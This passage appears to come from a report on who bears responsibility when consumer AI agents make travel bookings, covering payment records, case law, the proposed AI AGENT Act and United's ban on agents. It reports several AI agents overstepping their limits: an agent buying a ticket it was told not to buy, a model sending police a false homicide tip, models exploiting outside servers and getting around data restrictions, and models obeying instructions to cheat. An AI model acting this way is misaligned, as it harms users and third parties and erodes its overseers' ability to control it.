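If an agent shows several options instead of one, the user can compare them. In *UserBench*, GPT-4o was about twice as likely to include a suitable option when it could name several, but a program played the traveller, so the test doesn't show that a person would pick the right one. The agent also chooses what goes on the list. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that people are more likely to choose an option when another that is clearly worse than it is added. A company could use this to steer people towards a sponsored hotel. Agents already offer choices in other work.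 When Claude Code stops by itself, it most often does so to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to ask for approval.

Asking only before irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible. Nearly half of all actions on the service are software work, so the share may well be higher for an agent that buys tickets. Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one. But the agent would still filter and rank hotels without asking, because neither step is irreversible.

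Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Most of these measures suit companies that employ people to supervise agents, not someone booking a holiday. Planted errors might have a lasting effect only if they were frequent. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. These samples are very small, and visible failures made no difference when the researchers counted all the hidden defects that followed a visible failure. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

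A spending limit works even if the user isn't paying attention. A 20-dollar limit would have stopped Operator from spending 31 dollars on eggs. But a limit only restricts how much an agent can lose, and doesn't help it choose well. The budgets in Project Deal didn't stop one agent from overpaying for a broken bicycle.

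## Who answers for a choice that an agent made?

When an agent books the wrong flight, somebody loses money. The traveller may say they never asked for that flight, the airline may say it sold a valid ticket, and the agent's maker may say it warned users about mistakes. All three could be telling the truth. Who pays depends mostly on general rules about contracts, payments and negligence, which predate such agents.

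### A ticket the traveller told the agent not to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. Suppose a traveller similarly asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon under 250 euros and adds "don't book it yet". The agent finds one for 240 euros and buys the non-refundable ticket through a booking platform with the traveller's saved card.

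Everyone involved has accurate records of their own part.

| Party | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | The conversation, if the app keeps it | What the agent did on other companies' systems |
| Agent's maker | The instruction and the agent's steps | What the other companies recorded |
| Booking platform | An order from the traveller's account | That the traveller wanted this order |
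| Payment firm | A charge to a valid card | What the traveller told the agent |
| Airline | A valid ticket in the traveller's name | Who or what decided to buy it |

The platform had no reason to refuse the order. Many websites let an app act for a customer if it presents an access token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key. The traveller may have approved the app's access weeks earlier, for bookings in general. Luitel explains that a restriction on a single task can stay inside the agent maker's systems, where the seller never sees it. The maker therefore holds the best evidence of its agent's mistake.

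The parties also have to agree on who is the merchant of record, the company that handles refunds, disputed charges and fraud. The existing rules mostly still work when the traveller pays on an ordinary website, but Paul van Alfen, a travel payments consultant, calls payment by an agent "uncharted territory" in AltexSoft's *Are Travelers Ready to Pay and Check Out via Agentic AI Tools?* (2026). Asked who should be responsible for payment errors, he said "we don't know yet". The same article cites an Expedia survey in which 66% of travellers said they wouldn't trust an AI assistant to buy or book for them, a sensible position while nobody can tell them who would refund a mistake.

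### What payment records capture

Luitel proposes to send the instruction with the purchase. Before the agent starts, its maker would turn the request into rules that other companies' software can check, such as "search, but do not buy", and the traveller would approve them. The maker would then digitally sign a record linking those rules to the traveller's account and the agent. Every request the agent made for that task would include the same random reference number, so investigators could match the companies' records later. At checkout, the seller would check the purchase against the signed rules and block it if the rules forbid it. Each company would store its records in a way that reveals later changes.

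Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorized an agent to buy. In the version Google published in September 2025, a user who is present at the purchase signs a record of the exact basket and price. A user who will be absent signs limits in advance, and the agent may buy within them. In a dispute, these records can show what the user approved and what information each company received. But Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records.

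Official standards for consumers' agents are further off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but its first project covers agents that work inside organisations. NIST may later address agents that individuals use.

Even complete records would settle only whether the agent had permission. If it booked a noisy hotel within the traveller's limits, the records would help the companies by proving that the traveller had authorised such a booking.

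### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In the best-known ruling about a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in total and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to grant the lower fare.

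Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement through its chatbot, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the company's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

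The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it's hard to dispute its central point that a company can't treat the software it gives customers to use as a separate person when that software gets something wrong.

The Lisbon ticket is different because the agent was working for the traveller. The airline said nothing misleading and received what looked like an ordinary order. If software is part of whoever uses it, the reasoning that made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot may even make the traveller responsible for the agent. The traveller could try a similar argument against the agent's maker, especially if the agent wrongly told them the fare was refundable. But buying a ticket against instructions isn't a false statement, and makers warn users that their agents make mistakes, so this claim would probably be harder to win.

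### Contracts and cards when the agent acts for the customer

Contract law already allows software to make binding agreements. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The drafters were thinking of programs that followed fixed instructions, so the act gives little guidance about programs that don't follow their instructions.

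When a program makes a mistake, courts have also been reluctant to undo the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had reversed automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of the other side's mistake, and ruled that Quoine shouldn't have cancelled the trades. An airline that sells a flight at its normal price has even less reason to suspect a mistake.

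The traveller could dispute the charge with the card company, though the claim might fail. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A traveller who gave an agent their card has arguably given it apparent authority, whatever they told it about this flight.

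European law gives the traveller a stronger starting position. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies having consented, the payment firm must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rules. The firm could argue that the traveller consented by connecting the card to the agent, and it is uncertain whether courts would agree.

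Rights to cancel help more with goods than with travel. A European consumer who buys a shirt online can generally return it within 14 days for any reason, but the Consumer Rights Directive (2011) gives no such right for passenger transport or for hotel rooms on specific dates. Britain makes the same exceptions. In the United States, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away. The US rule would help the traveller if they booked directly with the airline and noticed the problem in time.

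Another British protection, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. It applies when the seller has broken the contract or misled the buyer, so it wouldn't help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

The EU rule closest to this problem is in the Package Travel Directive (2015). A trader that has agreed to arrange the booking of a package, such as a flight and hotel together, is liable for errors in the booking process unless the traveller or extraordinary circumstances caused them. If courts count an agent's maker as such a trader, a family whose agent booked a package to the wrong Naples could claim against the maker. The rule doesn't cover a flight booked on its own.

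A newer EU directive treats software as a product. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for an unwanted ticket. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026 (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would give people the right to use an agent on large online platforms, require the agents' makers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and impose duties on the agents, including a duty of loyalty.

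A June discussion draft of a bill from Senator Mark Warner's office defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to act for them in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records that the user could request. Users couldn't waive these duties in the terms of service.

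Buying the Lisbon ticket would break the duty to follow directions, but the traveller might still not get a refund. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, points out that the introduced bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and makers should divide the losses from a mistake. Its example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The draft also attributes violations to an agent's maker when there is "a pattern or practice" of them, and one mistaken booking might not qualify.

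Luitel finds a related gap in the bill's rules on records. The bill would require the agent to keep its own records and would direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying permission, but it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the seller and the payment firm.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though Warner could introduce it again. Senator Josh Hawley plans a different bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a law might not help someone whose agent mistakenly booked a ticket.

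### United's answer is to refuse the booking

Sellers can also avoid disputes by turning agents away. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (11 November 2026), United Airlines argued that customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose sensitive information, and that agents may buy things, change accounts or spend air miles by mistake. It added that automated check-in could break federal rules, because a person has to confirm that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The restriction covers United's own website and app as well as travel agencies and fare-comparison sites.

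Schlappig (2026) reports in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that United's new contract terms prohibit the use of AI agents to make, change or service a ticket. The terms define an agent very broadly, as software that takes even partly autonomous action, "whether or not" a person supervises or approves it. The definition also includes software that searches for flights, and Schlappig warns that the ban could affect tools that help people find seats they can buy with miles.

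Schlappig doubts that protecting customers is the real motive, and some evidence supports him. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the company wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. United's stated reasons also don't fully explain the ban. The rule about bags could justify keeping agents out of check-in, but not out of booking. The risk from shared passwords is real, but an agent with a limited access token wouldn't need the password.

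United's ban may leave travellers worse off in a dispute. Cross reports that the airline reserves the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the rule, so a traveller could lose a ticket the agent had booked correctly. If the agent made a mistake, United could reply that the traveller shouldn't have used an agent. However, United promises to tell customers where to get help after an unintended action. It also refers to "unauthorized" agents, which leaves room to approve some later.

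The AI AGENT Act might not override the ban. Warner's draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, and it isn't clear that an airline would qualify.

### Acts that leave no bill

A traveller can dispute a charge only after noticing it. Some things an agent does without being asked involve no charge, and they can go unnoticed for months.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police's form to send a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the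 description", though the website contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. Luitel's check at checkout wouldn't have caught the tip, because there was no checkout and no rule against it, since a list of forbidden actions covers only the mistakes its writer thought of.

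An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, 83 days before Anthropic published its report. The police said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Other models in Anthropic's report exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

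These cases show that a company with expert staff and full access to its model's records can take weeks to notice what the model has done, though they don't show how often a consumer's agent does something similar. A consumer who took two months to discover an unwanted ticket would have missed the 24-hour cancellation period and perhaps the flight. A guest might never discover that an agent had sent a hotel a rude email, because the hotel would assume that the guest had written it.

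### Who could have prevented the mistake?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the Lisbon ticket, that party is probably the agent's maker.

Suppose one in 500 of an agent's purchases goes against the user's instructions, with an average loss of 200 euros. The expected loss is 40 cents per purchase. A final check that costs the maker 2 cents per purchase and catches three-quarters of these mistakes would prevent 30 cents of that loss. A user who spends two minutes checking each purchase, and values their time at 12 euros an hour, gives up 40 cents of time, as much as the expected loss. But a maker that never pays for such mistakes has little financial reason to add the check, unless it fears losing customers.

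When the request was vague, the same argument suggests that the user should be responsible. Only the traveller knows what they mean by "a good hotel", and they can say so more easily than a company can guess. The maker could reasonably pay when an agent breaks a clear instruction, and the user when the instruction allowed the choice. This would need reliable records, because some people would falsely claim they had told the agent not to buy.

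Users should also bear some responsibility, because delegation can make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report for them. About 75% of people were honest when they had to give the program explicit rules, about half when they chose the example data it learned from, and 12% to 16% when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

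The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly asking for it. Many requests to agents are similarly vague. A traveller who asks for "the lowest fare you can get" might end up with a student discount they aren't entitled to, and could honestly say they never asked for it. The experiments involved small sums and no travel bookings, so the figures don't predict how many travellers would accept such a discount.

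Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. They didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But the models usually obeyed when told to cheat as much as possible, while people usually refused, even though obeying would have earned them more. Newer models may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it, though usually not to zero. A traveller could add "don't claim any discount I'm not entitled to", but people who benefit from a vague request have little reason to clarify it.
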